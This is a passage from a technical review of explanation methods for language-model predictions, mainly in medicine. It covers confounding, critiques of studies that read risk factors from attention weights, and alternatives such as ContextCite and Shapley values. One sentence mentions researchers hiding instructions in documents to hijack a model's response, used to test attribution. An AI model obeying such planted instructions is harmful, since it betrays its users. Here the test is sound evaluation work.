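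Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive treatment.

A hypothetical example shows why the rule is harmful. Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they get intensive care. Without it, 25% of them would die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts 5% for patients with asthma, but this prediction holds only while they get intensive care. If the hospital sends them home because their predicted risk is low, 25% of them die.

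If a language model learned the same pattern, a perfectly faithful heat map could highlight "asthma" without showing whether the word raised or lowered the predicted risk. A doctor would see a word that ought to matter in pneumonia and assume that it raised the risk. The highlight would make the model look sensible, so it might hide the error.

A signed highlight, such as "asthma: −6 points", is far more useful because it looks wrong, which should lead the doctor to ask why, as the rule did in the original project. The highlight correctly shows that the model lowers its prediction for asthma, and the model correctly learned that asthma patients in the data died less often, but neither fact reveals that intensive care was the reason. If the model reads a note written at admission, the note won't mention treatment the patient hasn't yet received.

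### Proxies and confounding

A confounder causes both a feature and an outcome, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. Schooling and Jones give the example of yellow fingers, which are correlated with lung cancer because smoking causes both. If a record mentions yellow fingers but not smoking, a model can use the fingers as a proxy for smoking. A faithful highlight on "yellow fingers" would then identify a real predictor of lung cancer but not a cause, so removing the stains wouldn't prevent the disease.

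Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define the causal effect of a feature X on an outcome Y as

effect = E[Y given do(X = 1)] − E[Y given do(X = −1)]

E is the average, and "do" means that somebody sets X to that value instead of observing it. (The values 1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the mean.) They used simulated data with five simple patterns to compare this effect with SHAP, a common attribution method that divides a prediction among the features. The medical examples in the table are illustrations. Those about alcohol and yellow fingers come from Schooling and Jones.

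| Pattern | Example | High SHAP score? | Causal effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Smoking and chest infections | Yes | Yes |
| Cause that works through another feature | Alcohol causes strokes by raising blood pressure, and the record includes blood pressure | No | Yes |
| Common cause in the record | Yellow fingers and lung cancer, and the record mentions smoking | No | No |
| Consequence of the outcome | An infection and the antibiotics for it | Yes | No |
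| Consequence of the outcome and of something else | Hospital admission, which can follow an infection or a broken hip | Yes | No |

Consequences are a particular danger with free text, because notes often contain clues about what is about to happen. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) examines models that predict when patients will leave hospital and rely on wording that reveals the answer. The method finds such words with SHAP and masks the most explicit ones. The paper doesn't present it as a way to identify causes of discharge, and a model may still infer the masked words from the surrounding text.

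The hospital can be a confounder. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% from the other. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Another network could identify the hospital system from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. A clinic's letterhead or favourite abbreviations could give a language model the same information.

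Correlated features also make it arbitrary which word receives a high attribution score. If "smoker" and "chronic cough" always occurred together in the training records, a model could rely on either or both and make the same predictions. An attribution might then give one of them a score of 0, even though the other predicts the outcome no better. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tests for a related error, in which language models wrongly infer drug use from a note's mention of smoking or alcohol. It compares how often models falsely report drug use in notes with and without such mentions.

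### What the record leaves out and what it adds

An attribution can only highlight text the model was given. If nobody asked whether the patient smokes, there is no word about smoking to highlight, even though smoking may be the main reason for the patient's risk.

Missing information can also affect a prediction. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, a value of 0 for a kidney test usually meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal, and the model predicted a lower risk for those patients. Doctors seem to have skipped the test for people who looked healthy. When a test is missing from a written note, attention weights can't highlight it because there is no token for it.

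The amount of text reflects illness too. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that patients classed as severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. The time of a test can also matter, because hospitals collect most blood samples early in the morning and a test at another time suggests that someone was worried. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of a test order sometimes predicts death better than the result does. A highlight on "03:10" could accurately show what the model used and point to a real predictor, but the risk comes from whatever worried the doctor.

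Records also contain text that doesn't describe the patient, such as field names. If every record contains "Sex:", that word can't distinguish patients who fall ill from those who don't, however much attention it gets; only the value after it can. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found that outside the middle layers, the general instructions at the start of the prompt received more attention than the question or the table. In the middle layers, attention was concentrated on the cells relevant to the question.

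Formatting can change predictions as well as attention. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu and colleagues converted the same data from sentences to JSON, a format that lists each field name with its value. This changed the error of a GPT-4o-mini model trained on the task by 24%. A faithful attribution for such a model might highlight a bracket, since the bracket could have affected the prediction.

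### One patient and the population

An explanation of one prediction applies only to that patient. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 features and showed which features raised the predicted risk most for each of three patients. Two had a predicted risk of about 93%. The main reasons were earlier hospital stays for one and drugs for the other, mostly for cancer and the side effects of its treatment. Neither patient's list would serve as a general list of risk factors for readmission.

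The direction of the effect can also differ between patients. In the same model, a few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, while 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it, because many of those patients came regularly for dialysis and received good care. Averaging attention over thousands of patients doesn't solve this. A word that appears in every record can have a high average weight without predicting anything. A rare but serious condition may have a low average because few records mention it.

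### From attribution to risk factor

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls interpreting an attribution as a causal effect a "pervasive failure" and argues that this interpretation requires a separate, explicit causal model. A faithful attribution can still suggest candidate risk factors, but how to confirm them depends on what is being claimed about them.

To show that a word names a predictor, researchers have to compare how often patients with and without the feature actually fell ill, preferably among patients the model wasn't trained on. Comparing the model's predictions for the two groups isn't enough, because that only shows what the model has learned.

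To show that the feature matters for its own sake, they also have to adjust for confounders. Suppose 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, whatever the colour of their fingers. If 90% of people with yellow fingers smoke, and 20% of the others do, the rates are

yellow fingers: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%

other people: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

Yellow fingers appear to triple the risk, but among smokers, and among non-smokers, they make no difference.

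Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025) explain in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* that an analysis should adjust for confounders in the record, but not for steps between cause and outcome, such as blood pressure when studying whether alcohol causes strokes, or for features that both the suspected cause and the outcome influence. Choosing correctly requires assumptions about what causes what. Of the 58 medical papers they reviewed that tried to explain an outcome, only three included a diagram of such assumptions.

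Confounders can also be missing from the data. Schooling and Jones describe one warning sign, which is that a treatment appears to affect something it has no reason to affect. Studies of hormone replacement therapy seemed to show that it protected women from heart disease, but also from accidents. The women who took it probably differed in other ways. Statistical software can't fully make up for the missing information. Flaxman and colleagues trained a network to estimate causal effects from tables of data. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects in simple simulated data, but this fell to 0.74 with hidden confounders.

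Repeating the analysis at other hospitals helps to expose proxies such as a letterhead, and finding the same pattern in other models shows that it isn't an accident of one training run. But neither check would have exposed the asthma problem, because several types of model learned the same rule from the same patients, and the rule would probably hold at any hospital that sends people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care.

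A causal claim therefore needs a study that can test cause and effect, ideally a randomised trial. When a trial is impossible, researchers can sometimes use genetic differences instead, as they did for C-reactive protein. Observational data can also support a causal claim, but the conditions are demanding. According to Reinhammar and Waernbaum, researchers must have measured all the important confounders before the treatment or exposure began, and every type of patient must have had some chance of receiving each treatment.

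The pneumonia data may not meet the last condition. To learn how dangerous it is to send patients with asthma home, researchers would need comparable patients with asthma whom doctors did send home. If doctors sent almost none home, researchers can't estimate the danger from the records, even if the model is accurate and its highlights are faithful. They also couldn't ethically run a trial to measure it.

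## Studies that read risk factors from attention weights

Software engineers at Meta submit tens of thousands of code changes a day, and about two in every thousand cause an outage. A language model scores the risk of each change before it takes effect, but engineers can't tell from the score alone what to inspect. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) therefore used the model's attention weights to highlight the parts that seem most likely to cause problems.

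Other teams have used attention weights to explain predictions about patients and companies. Roshani, Zhou and colleagues built a phone app that predicts severe Covid-19 in children and lists the features with the highest weights (*Generative Large Language Model—Powered Conversational AI App for Personalized Risk Assessment*, 2025). Wei and colleagues ranked the words in the medical records of HIV patients in Tanzania. Chen, Ruan and colleagues predicted the risk class that an anaesthetist assigns before surgery (*Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, 2026). Paolo, Greco and colleagues predicted how long patients with lung cancer would live (*Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer*, 2025). Tan and Kok predicted how risky a company's shares would be in the year after its annual report (*Explainable AI for Comprehensive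 Risk Assessment for Financial Reports*, 2025).

The last column of the table refers to the three claims about attention. The first is that attention lets a model use relevant context, the second is that the weights show what the model relied on, and the third is that the weights pick out risk factors.

| Study | Weights used | How the team combined them | What it compared or tested | Claim this bears on |
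|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Last layer, at the model's answer | Average over heads, then by line, block or file | Lines that engineers blamed for an outage | Third, in part |
| Roshani and colleagues | Output layer | Average over the tokens of each feature | Nothing | None |
| Wei and colleagues | Described in a supplement | By word or feature | Ranking from another type of model | None |
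| Chen and colleagues | Last layer | Average over heads, then by phrase | The team's own medical judgement | None |
| Paolo and colleagues | Two attention steps trained for the task | Words within sentences, then sentences within records | Equal weights; shuffled training labels; experts' opinions | First; second, weakly; none |
| Tan and Kok | Last layer, plus a separate step for sentences | Average over heads, multiplied by the sentence's weight | Removal of highly weighted words and sentences | Second |

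### Code that caused outages

Meta's model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that the company trained further on past code changes. It outputs a single token, 0 or 1, for whether a change could cause an outage. Liu and colleagues take the last layer's attention weights at that token and average them over all heads, which leaves out information that earlier layers had already moved between positions. They then average the results within each line to get a line score. They score each hunk (a block of neighbouring changed lines) by summing its 20 highest line scores, and they give test files a score of zero because those rarely cause outages.

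To evaluate the highlights, the team collected changes that had caused outages. One expert, usually the engineer who wrote the change, marked the lines responsible, and three other engineers checked them. The team kept only the changes where the first expert was highly confident. It counted a change as covered if at least one highlighted block contained a marked line. The last column divides coverage by the share of lines an engineer would have to read.

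| Highlighted | Changes covered | Lines to read | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 lines | 30.76% | 7.60% | 4.0 |
| Top 20 lines | 42.30% | 15.20% | 2.8 |
| Top 30 lines | 53.85% | 22.80% | 2.4 |
| Top block | 30.76% | 15.37% | 2.0 |
| Top 2 blocks | 53.85% | 26.28% | 2.0 |
| Top 3 blocks | 64.38% | 38.15% | 1.7 |
| Top file | 50.00% | 41.90% | 1.2 |
| Top 2 files | 69.23% | 60.50% | 1.1 |
| Top 3 files | 92.30% | 78.61% | 1.2 |

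Liu and colleagues prefer the top two blocks because scattered single lines are hard to understand without the surrounding code. They did not compare the highlights with random ones or with those of another method, so it is hard to tell how good 53.85% is. As a rough baseline, if each change has one faulty line, blocks picked at random would contain it about as often as the share of lines they cover, so the ratio of faults found to lines covered would be about 1. The highlighted blocks do about twice as well as that, and whole files do barely better than chance.

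Single lines have the best ratios, but these may not reflect a real advantage over random picks. If a fault covers several lines and finding any one of them counts, random picks do better than the yardstick. In a change of 132 lines with five faulty ones, ten random lines would include at least one faulty line 33% of the time, slightly more than the 30.76% in the table. The paper doesn't report how many lines the engineers marked per change.

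It doesn't state the number of changes either, but most of the percentages fit a total of 26. For example, 14 of 26 is 53.85% and 8 of 26 is 30.77%. This is an inference, and one reported figure, 64.38%, doesn't fit. It may be a typing error for 65.38%, which is 17 of 26. If the total is 26, the 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about 35% to 71%, and the apparent advantage of the top 20 lines over the top block, at almost the same reading effort, comes from three changes.

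Short changes may also have raised the coverage, because highlighting the top two blocks automatically covers any change with only one or two. The paper defines the reading effort as the average of each change's percentage, which would account for this. But every percentage in the table equals the average number of lines to read divided by about 132, so the team seems to have divided one average by another. A few short changes would then raise the coverage while hardly affecting the reading effort. If four of the 26 changes had only one or two blocks, for instance, the highlights would have included the fault in 10 of the other 22, or 45%.

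Even so, this is the best evidence in the six studies that high weights can point to real causes of trouble, because the engineers marked the code that broke something, whereas most medical data only show which features are associated with a bad outcome. The result partly supports the third claim, although a line that caused one outage may not belong to a type of code that makes outages more likely in general. It doesn't support the second claim, and Liu and colleagues say they don't claim the highlights match the model's reasoning.

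The test also differs from daily use because every change in it had caused an outage. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's earlier work caught just over 40% of outages by stopping the riskiest 10% of changes. About 20 in every 10,000 changes cause an outage, so stopping the riskiest 1,000 would catch about eight. More than 99% of the stopped changes would contain no outage-causing line, but the method would still highlight two blocks in each because it always picks the highest scores.

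When the team added the highlights to Meta's code review tool, it received 55 pieces of feedback, 48 of them negative. Seventeen of the negative responses included a comment, and the comments contained three main complaints:

- The tool highlighted test files and automatically generated code, because the filter for such files was incomplete.
- It highlighted boilerplate and common patterns instead of the specific change that might cause a problem.
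- It didn't show whether the highlighted code had raised or lowered the risk score.

Dissatisfied users may be more likely to write in, so 48 of 55 is not a fair measure of how many engineers disliked the tool, but the complaints are still informative. Better filters could fix the first complaint, but the third arises because the weights are never negative. Liu and colleagues write that their method is measurably better than having no highlights, but acknowledge that they haven't yet measured whether engineers resolve problems faster or cause fewer outages.

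### Other reasons for a high weight

None of the medical studies had the equivalent of a marked faulty line. The researchers mostly inferred from a high weight that the feature mattered to the prediction, but in each case the word's position, frequency or surroundings could also explain the weight.

The Covid-19 study used data on 393 children from two American emergency departments, 109 of whom became severely ill. Roshani and colleagues described each child by 15 binary features, such as whether the child had a cough. They turned these features into a short text that ended by asking whether the patient showed severe symptoms. For each feature, they averaged the attention weights over the tokens of its name and value.

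In the paper's example of a child with a positive prediction, the five features with the most attention were the antibody test (feature 15 in the paper's numbering), the lung check (13), nausea or vomiting (12), cough (9) and eye redness (14). These include all of the last four features. The prompt probably follows the same order, though this is an inference. If it does, those four features came directly before the question.

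Only 11 of the 3,003 possible sets of five features (0.4%) contain all of the last four. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was noticed afterwards in a single child. Position bias is still a serious rival explanation, since attention can favour the last items in a list whatever they contain. Lung problems and a cough are plausible signs of severe Covid-19, so a doctor who saw only the list would have no reason to suspect position bias.

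Reversing the order of the features would be a simple check. If the antibody test drops down the ranking when it comes first in the prompt, its high weight was at least partly due to its position. Roshani and colleagues report no such check. Their app nevertheless stores the top features with each risk score and shows them to patients and clinicians as the most important factors. The app attaches the score to the feature's name, which can also mislead. Only 12 of the 393 children had red eyes, so a parent could see "eye redness" among the main reasons for a prediction even though their child's eyes are fine.

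The wording of a prompt may explain some of the results for HIV. Wei and colleagues had Llama 3.1 summarize each patient's record, and trained one version of the model to make predictions from the summaries alone. The items with the highest attention were "sex", "age", "gaps in follow-up care", "delayed appointments", "missed appointments" and "ART adherence". (ART is the standard drug treatment for HIV.) The last four almost exactly match the summary prompt, which had suggested covering missed or delayed appointments and gaps in follow-up care related to ART adherence.

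These phrases probably appear in the summaries of many patients who attended every appointment, for example as "no missed appointments". Their high scores could therefore reflect how often or where they occur, rather than how well they distinguish patients who will drop out of care. The weights are poor evidence that missed appointments predict dropping out, although this may well be true.

Another version of the model received the full record as well as the summary. In that version, the item "summary" got the most attention, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the summarized information was crucial. But the score may belong only to the word "summary", which may be a heading that is identical for every patient, or it may cover the whole summary, in which case the length of the text may have contributed. Comparing the versions' accuracy is a more useful way to find out whether the summary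 mattered, but the paper has no version that received only the full record.

In the anaesthesia study, the text was already full of medical terms before the model processed it. Chen and colleagues had converted laboratory values and vital signs into descriptions such as "anemia" or "renal impairment", and had removed common English words such as "the" from the free text. They then averaged the last layer's weights over all heads, merged the tokens into phrases, and listed the 30 phrases with the most attention at the model's answer. For one patient in risk class III, these included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old".

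A random list of phrases might also look like good medical reasoning. If 40% of the phrases in a record name a disease, symptom or abnormal result, thirty phrases picked at random would include about 12 of them. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their lists with random ones, and they note that some phrases with high attention had little clinical relevance. They call the analysis exploratory and warn that it may reflect statistical correlations. But elsewhere in the article they write that the attention plots "further confirm" that the model focuses on terms such as diabetes and stroke, as a clinician would.

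Paolo and colleagues trained two attention steps specifically for their lung cancer task. A separate model first found 25 types of terms, such as drugs, symptoms and cancer stages, in the patients' Italian medical reports. The first attention step weighted the terms within each sentence, and the second weighted the sentences. The types of terms with high average attention included other diseases and the cancer's tissue type, but also the patient's weight and height.

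Body weight could be informative, since people with advanced cancer often lose weight. But its score may also depend on sentence length. If the attention weights within each sentence add up to 1, as they do with a softmax, they average 0.5 per term in a sentence with two terms and 0.1 in a sentence with ten. Height and body weight often appear together in a short sentence. Their scores might be high even if the second attention step gave that sentence little weight, because the ranking by type used only the attention weights from the first step.

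Tan and Kok didn't rank words for a single company but made word clouds for groups of them. They used TinyBERT, a small transformer, to process the section of each annual report in which managers discuss the company's results. To score a word, they multiplied its attention weight within the sentence by the weight of the sentence. They then took the following steps:

1. They divided the reports into groups with low, medium and high predicted risk.
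2. In each report, they kept the 30% of tokens with the highest scores.
3. They added up each word's scores over all reports in a group.
4. They subtracted the word's highest total in any other group and discarded words whose result was zero or less.

A word in the high-risk cloud goes with a higher predicted risk, whereas ordinary attention weights don't show whether a word goes with higher or lower risk. But this link may come from how often the word occurs. Suppose "dilution" gets a score of 0.01 every time it appears, and appears 500 times in the high-risk reports, 100 times in the medium-risk ones and 50 times in the low-risk ones. Its totals are 5, 1 and 0.5, so it gets a score of 4 in the high-risk cloud, although the model gave it the same attention everywhere. A cloud based on word counts would show the same contrast.

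### Comparisons with other models

Wei and colleagues plotted the language model's attention scores next to the feature importance of a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees. The gradient boosting model ranked "age" and the number of pills highest, followed by the days since diagnosis and the patient's weight. "Age" is near the top of both rankings, but "sex" is near the top only for the language model. Wei and colleagues take the differences as a sign that the language model has a more nuanced understanding of how patients engage with their care.

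Two models can rely on different features and both be accurate, so whether the two rankings agree doesn't show whether the attention scores are right. The rankings also measure different things. The meaning of "sex" as a risk factor is unclear too, because the score doesn't show whether the model predicts a higher risk for men or for women.

The language model was better than gradient boosting at predicting which patients would miss a scheduled visit by 28 days or more. Its AUC was 0.77 in the region where the researchers trained it and 0.71 in another region, compared with 0.71 and 0.65 for gradient boosting. The two were equal at predicting detectable virus in the blood, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.64. The advantage for missed visits shows that the language model extracted something useful from the records. It might have come from the phrases about appointments, but researchers would have to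 remove them from the summaries to find out.

In the anaesthesia study, the simpler model, XGBoost, outperformed the fine-tuned Llama 3. XGBoost is a form of gradient boosting, and it used only weighted word frequencies. It classified 81.5% of the 4,899 test patients correctly, against 78.0% for Llama 3. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which corrects for unequal class sizes, was 0.613, against 0.533 for Llama 3. Llama 3 was slightly more accurate only on the 694 shortest records, at 87.9% against 87.3%.

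A doctor who chose Llama 3 for its highlights would therefore give up some accuracy. The loss matters most at the extremes. The model misclassified every healthy patient (class I) and placed most patients with life-threatening disease (class IV) in class III. For class IV patients, the highlights may show the right diseases while the prediction understates how dangerous they are.

The risk class also records an anaesthetist's judgement rather than what happened to the patient. Even a perfectly faithful highlight on "cirrhosis" would show only what led the model to imitate that judgement. It couldn't show that cirrhosis leads to complications during surgery, though doctors have other good reasons to believe it does. The study therefore can't establish the third claim, however well its attention analysis works.

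Tan and Kok's model had only a small advantage over a simple classifier based on word frequencies. In three of the seven test years, the classifier was better at predicting how much a company's share price would fluctuate. In most years, it was also better at predicting skewness, which describes whether large gains or large losses are more common. Much of the useful information was evidently in which words a report contained, so attention may not have been needed to find it.

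### What the experts approved

Doctors gave their opinions in three of the studies. They evaluated attention weights in only one; in the other two, they evaluated explanations that the model wrote in sentences. A reader who sees "physicians evaluated the explanations" can easily confuse these two kinds of evaluation.

In the HIV study, two physicians in Tanzania read summaries of 20 patients' records and predicted who would drop out of care. They agreed with the model on 13 patients and considered 12 of its written justifications for them sensible. They disagreed with the model on the other seven and found its justifications unhelpful, although the model turned out to be right about four of these patients.

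The numbers are tiny, but the physicians' approval seems to have depended on whether they agreed with the prediction. If they could recognize good reasons whether or not they agreed, they should have found at least some of the justifications for the four correct predictions helpful. The physicians were also not judging the attention scores, so their approval does not support the ranking that put "sex" and "age" near the top.

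Chen and colleagues had two anaesthetists review written explanations for 40 patients without knowing which class the model had predicted. The anaesthetists found no invented details in 86% of their 80 ratings, minor ones in 7.5% and serious ones in 6%. They rated 91% of the explanations as consistent with the rules for assigning risk classes.

This review is more careful than the one in Tanzania, and it shows that the model can write sensible explanations. But Chen and colleagues used one prompt to get the explanations and another to measure the model's predictions, and they had trained the model only on the risk classes. As they acknowledge, the explanations may therefore describe reasons that played no part in the original prediction. The review also provides no evidence about the phrases with high attention.

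Paolo and colleagues did test the weights in their lung cancer study. They coloured the sentences in four patients' reports by importance and asked four experts to rate their agreement with the colours from 0 ("completely disagree") to 4 ("completely agree"). They reported an overall agreement of 67.2%, which they called substantial.

The 67.2% agreement may be a share of the maximum score, and is probably not the share of cases in which the experts agreed. Four experts who each rated four reports could give at most 64 points, and 43 of 64 is 67.2%. If so, the average answer was 2.7, between "neutral" (2) and "agree" (3), and experts who always answered "neutral" would have scored 50%. The result would then show mild approval, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

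The experts objected that the diagnosis and the descriptions of some scans deserved more weight. Paolo and colleagues reply that nearly all the patients had the same diagnosis, so it couldn't help the model tell them apart. This is a good argument, and it shows why an expert's disagreement doesn't prove the weights are wrong. A doctor may consider the diagnosis the most important fact about a patient, even when it doesn't help predict which of 231 patients with that diagnosis will die first.

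### Changing the weights, the labels or the text

Paolo and colleagues also give the clearest support for the first claim, because they compared their model with versions that lacked some or all of the attention steps. They measured accuracy with a concordance index, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who dies first.

| Version | Concordance index |
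|---|---|
| Both attention steps | 0.639 |
| Attention only between sentences | 0.624 |
| Eight features chosen by doctors, without the reports | 0.590 |
| Attention only between words | 0.570 |
| Equal weights for all terms | 0.558 |

Learned weights clearly worked better than equal ones, so attention helped the model use relevant information. Most of the benefit came from weighting the sentences, and the difference between the top two rows was not statistically significant. The index is low in every version, given that guessing would score 0.5, and the model's highlights can't be a more reliable guide to survival than its predictions are.

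To test whether the weights depend on real survival information, the team trained another model on the same reports with the survival data randomly shuffled among patients. The average cosine similarity between the two models' attention weights was 0.578 (1 means proportional weights, 0 means no overlap), which Paolo and colleagues interpret as a substantial difference.

It is hard to say whether a cosine similarity of 0.578 is low. Two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, while lists with a few very large numbers can score much lower. The study needed to compare two models trained on the correct data from different random starting values. If their similarity were 0.9, a score of 0.578 would show that the survival data shape the weights, but if it were 0.6, the test would show almost nothing. A value as low as 0.6 is plausible because attention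 weights varied widely between training runs in some experiments on the older classifiers.

Chen and colleagues made a more informative change when they left the anaesthesia plan out of the input, although they did it for another reason. They worried that the plan might reveal the answer, since an anaesthetist chooses it partly based on the patient's risk class. Without it, the share of correct classes fell from 78.0% to 73.4%, and the correlation coefficient from 0.533 to 0.422.

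This is good evidence that the model used the plan. The attention examples didn't show that it had, because the highly weighted terms the article discusses are diseases, abnormal findings and ages. A doctor who looked only at those terms would think the model had based its prediction on the patient's illnesses, when it had partly relied on a colleague's conclusion. The plan is also a consequence of the perceived risk, so a high weight on it would have correctly shown what the model used without identifying a risk factor.

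Tan and Kok removed the words and sentences with the most attention from company reports and measured how the predictions changed. This is the right kind of test for the second claim if one also measures the effect of removing other words, but it can't test the third. For example, the phrase "clinical trial" may be common in reports from young drug companies, whose shares fluctuate a lot. Deleting the phrase could lower the predicted risk, but the shares would fluctuate just as much if the managers had left it out.

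Tan and Kok also argue that attention gives more accurate explanations than methods that alter the text, because the weights come directly from the model. But coming from the model doesn't show that the weights measure influence. Tan and Kok cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to *Attention is not Explanation*, among other works, but the reply doesn't support their conclusion. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the definition of explanation, and that Jain and Wallace's experiments don't disprove its usefulness.

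### A warning from anaesthesiology

Some medical researchers have begun to object to this use of attention. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) write in their review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, that "attention weights are not feature importance scores" and that clinical papers often confuse the two. They cite Jain and Wallace's finding that very different weights can produce the same prediction. To illustrate the mistake, they describe an anaesthetist who sees a high weight on one moment in a recording of brain activity and concludes that this moment determined the predicted depth of anaesthesia.

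The warning is justified, but the dispute over those experiments showed that the altered weights are not the best argument for it. The anaesthesia plan is a more practical example, because there the researchers changed the input and found an influence that their attention examples had not shown.

Wang and colleagues don't apply their own warning consistently, since they go on to credit attention with "genuine interpretability" for recordings that change over time. In one model, fast brain waves were associated with lighter anaesthesia, and slow waves received more weight when the model predicted deeper anaesthesia. This is what physiologists would expect, which makes the weights plausible. Showing that the model relied on the slow waves would require filtering them out of the recording and checking whether the predicted depth changes.

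It is also unknown whether such explanations help patients. According to Wang and colleagues, no prospective trial in anaesthesia has compared the same kind of prediction model with and without explanations.

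## Other ways to find what a model relied on

All six teams had alternatives to attention weights. Some methods measure the influence of text by removing it, and others estimate it by tracing the output backward through the network. Researchers can also prompt the model to explain its output.

### Removing text

Leave-one-out deletes one piece of the text, runs the model again and records the change:

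score of piece i = f(whole text) − f(text without piece i)

Here f is the model's output, such as a predicted risk. The method needs one extra run per piece and no access to the model's internals.

In an invented example, a model predicts a 40% risk that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The attention weights in the table are averages over all heads, rescaled to add up to 1 after removing the start-of-text marker.

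| Sentence in the note | Attention | Risk without the sentence | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, 78. | 0.45 | 38% | 2 points |
| Severe emphysema. | 0.15 | 37% | 3 points |
| On home oxygen. | 0.10 | 36% | 4 points |
| No admissions this year. | 0.30 | 50% | −10 points |

A heat map of the attention weights would be darkest on "Female, 78.", perhaps only because it comes first, but this sentence has the least influence. The next darkest sentence is the only one that lowers the predicted risk, which you can tell from the minus sign but not from the colour.

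However, the two lung sentences are redundant, like the two mentions of "smoker" in the earlier note, so leave-one-out makes the patient's lungs look almost irrelevant. If deleting both sentences lowers the prediction from 40% to 15%, their joint effect is 25 points, although their individual scores add up to 7.

Random deletions can reveal such a joint effect. *ContextCite* uses them as follows:

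1. Delete each sentence of the context with a probability of one half.
2. Record the probability p that the model gives to its original response, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Repeat this at least 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the results from which sentences were present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

The fitting method, LASSO, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98.

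An ordinary linear fit to all 16 possible versions of the invented note assigns 12 percentage points to "Severe emphysema" and 13 to "On home oxygen", assuming that the other two sentences have the same effect whatever else the note contains. Some versions lack both lung sentences, so the fit includes the drop from removing both, which leave-one-out does not measure.

With 32 ablations, *ContextCite* matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention and gradients on summaries and two sets of questions. In another test, the researchers hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, and the method ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. Planting a cause is a better check than getting a doctor's approval, because the researchers know what changed the output.

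### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Imagine adding the four sentences to an empty note in random order. "Severe emphysema" raises the predicted risk by 21 points if it comes before "On home oxygen" (from 15% to 36% when the other two sentences are there), but by only 3 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 12 points. The general formula is

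value of i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of pieces, |S| is the number of pieces in S, and v is the model's output for the pieces that are present. The four values are 2, 12, 13 and −10. They add up to 17, the difference between the full note's 40% and the 23% that the model predicts for an empty note. Leave-one-out scores don't generally add up in this way.

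*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies the method to FinBERT, a small transformer that rates financial text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A sentence about strong earnings for the quarter scored 0.94, while a neutral version scored −0.04. The method attributed 0.95 of this 0.98 difference to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "for this quarter". The paper also proves that a word cannot get a negative Shapley value if it never lowers the score, whatever the other words are. Attention weights offer no comparable guarantee about whether a word raises or lowers the score.

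The result depends on what replaces the removed word. Chen and Guo replaced "earnings" with "financial statement" instead of deleting it, and a different replacement would change the scores. The invented note has the same problem, since replacing "No admissions this year" with "Three admissions this year" is a different test from deleting it.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because exact Shapley values require 2ⁿ versions of a text with n sentences. That is 16 versions for four sentences but more than a million for 20. KernelSHAP, a common shortcut, samples some of the versions and fits a linear model to the results, much as ContextCite does. According to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), KernelSHAP concentrates on versions with very few or very many pieces, where the effect of a single piece is easiest to see.

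### Gradients and relevance propagation

Gradient methods don't require running the model repeatedly. A single backward pass, from the output to the input, gives the gradients for every token, however long the text is, but it requires access to the model's parameters and a lot of memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that on Llama 3.1 8B, the backward pass took about eight times as long as AT2, a method that learns how to weight the attention heads.

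A gradient measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. If the emphysema sentence and the oxygen sentence are each enough to support the prediction, a tiny change to either has almost no effect, so both may get small scores. Integrated gradients average the gradient over many steps between a neutral input and the real one. Chen and Guo object that this method treats words as points on a continuous scale, although most of the vectors between the two inputs don't correspond to any word.

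Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in turn, working back from the output to the tokens. Each number's share of the score is called its relevance. If a number in the network is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and its relevance is also 4, its three inputs receive relevances of 3, 2 and −1. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the total relevance stays the same in every layer.

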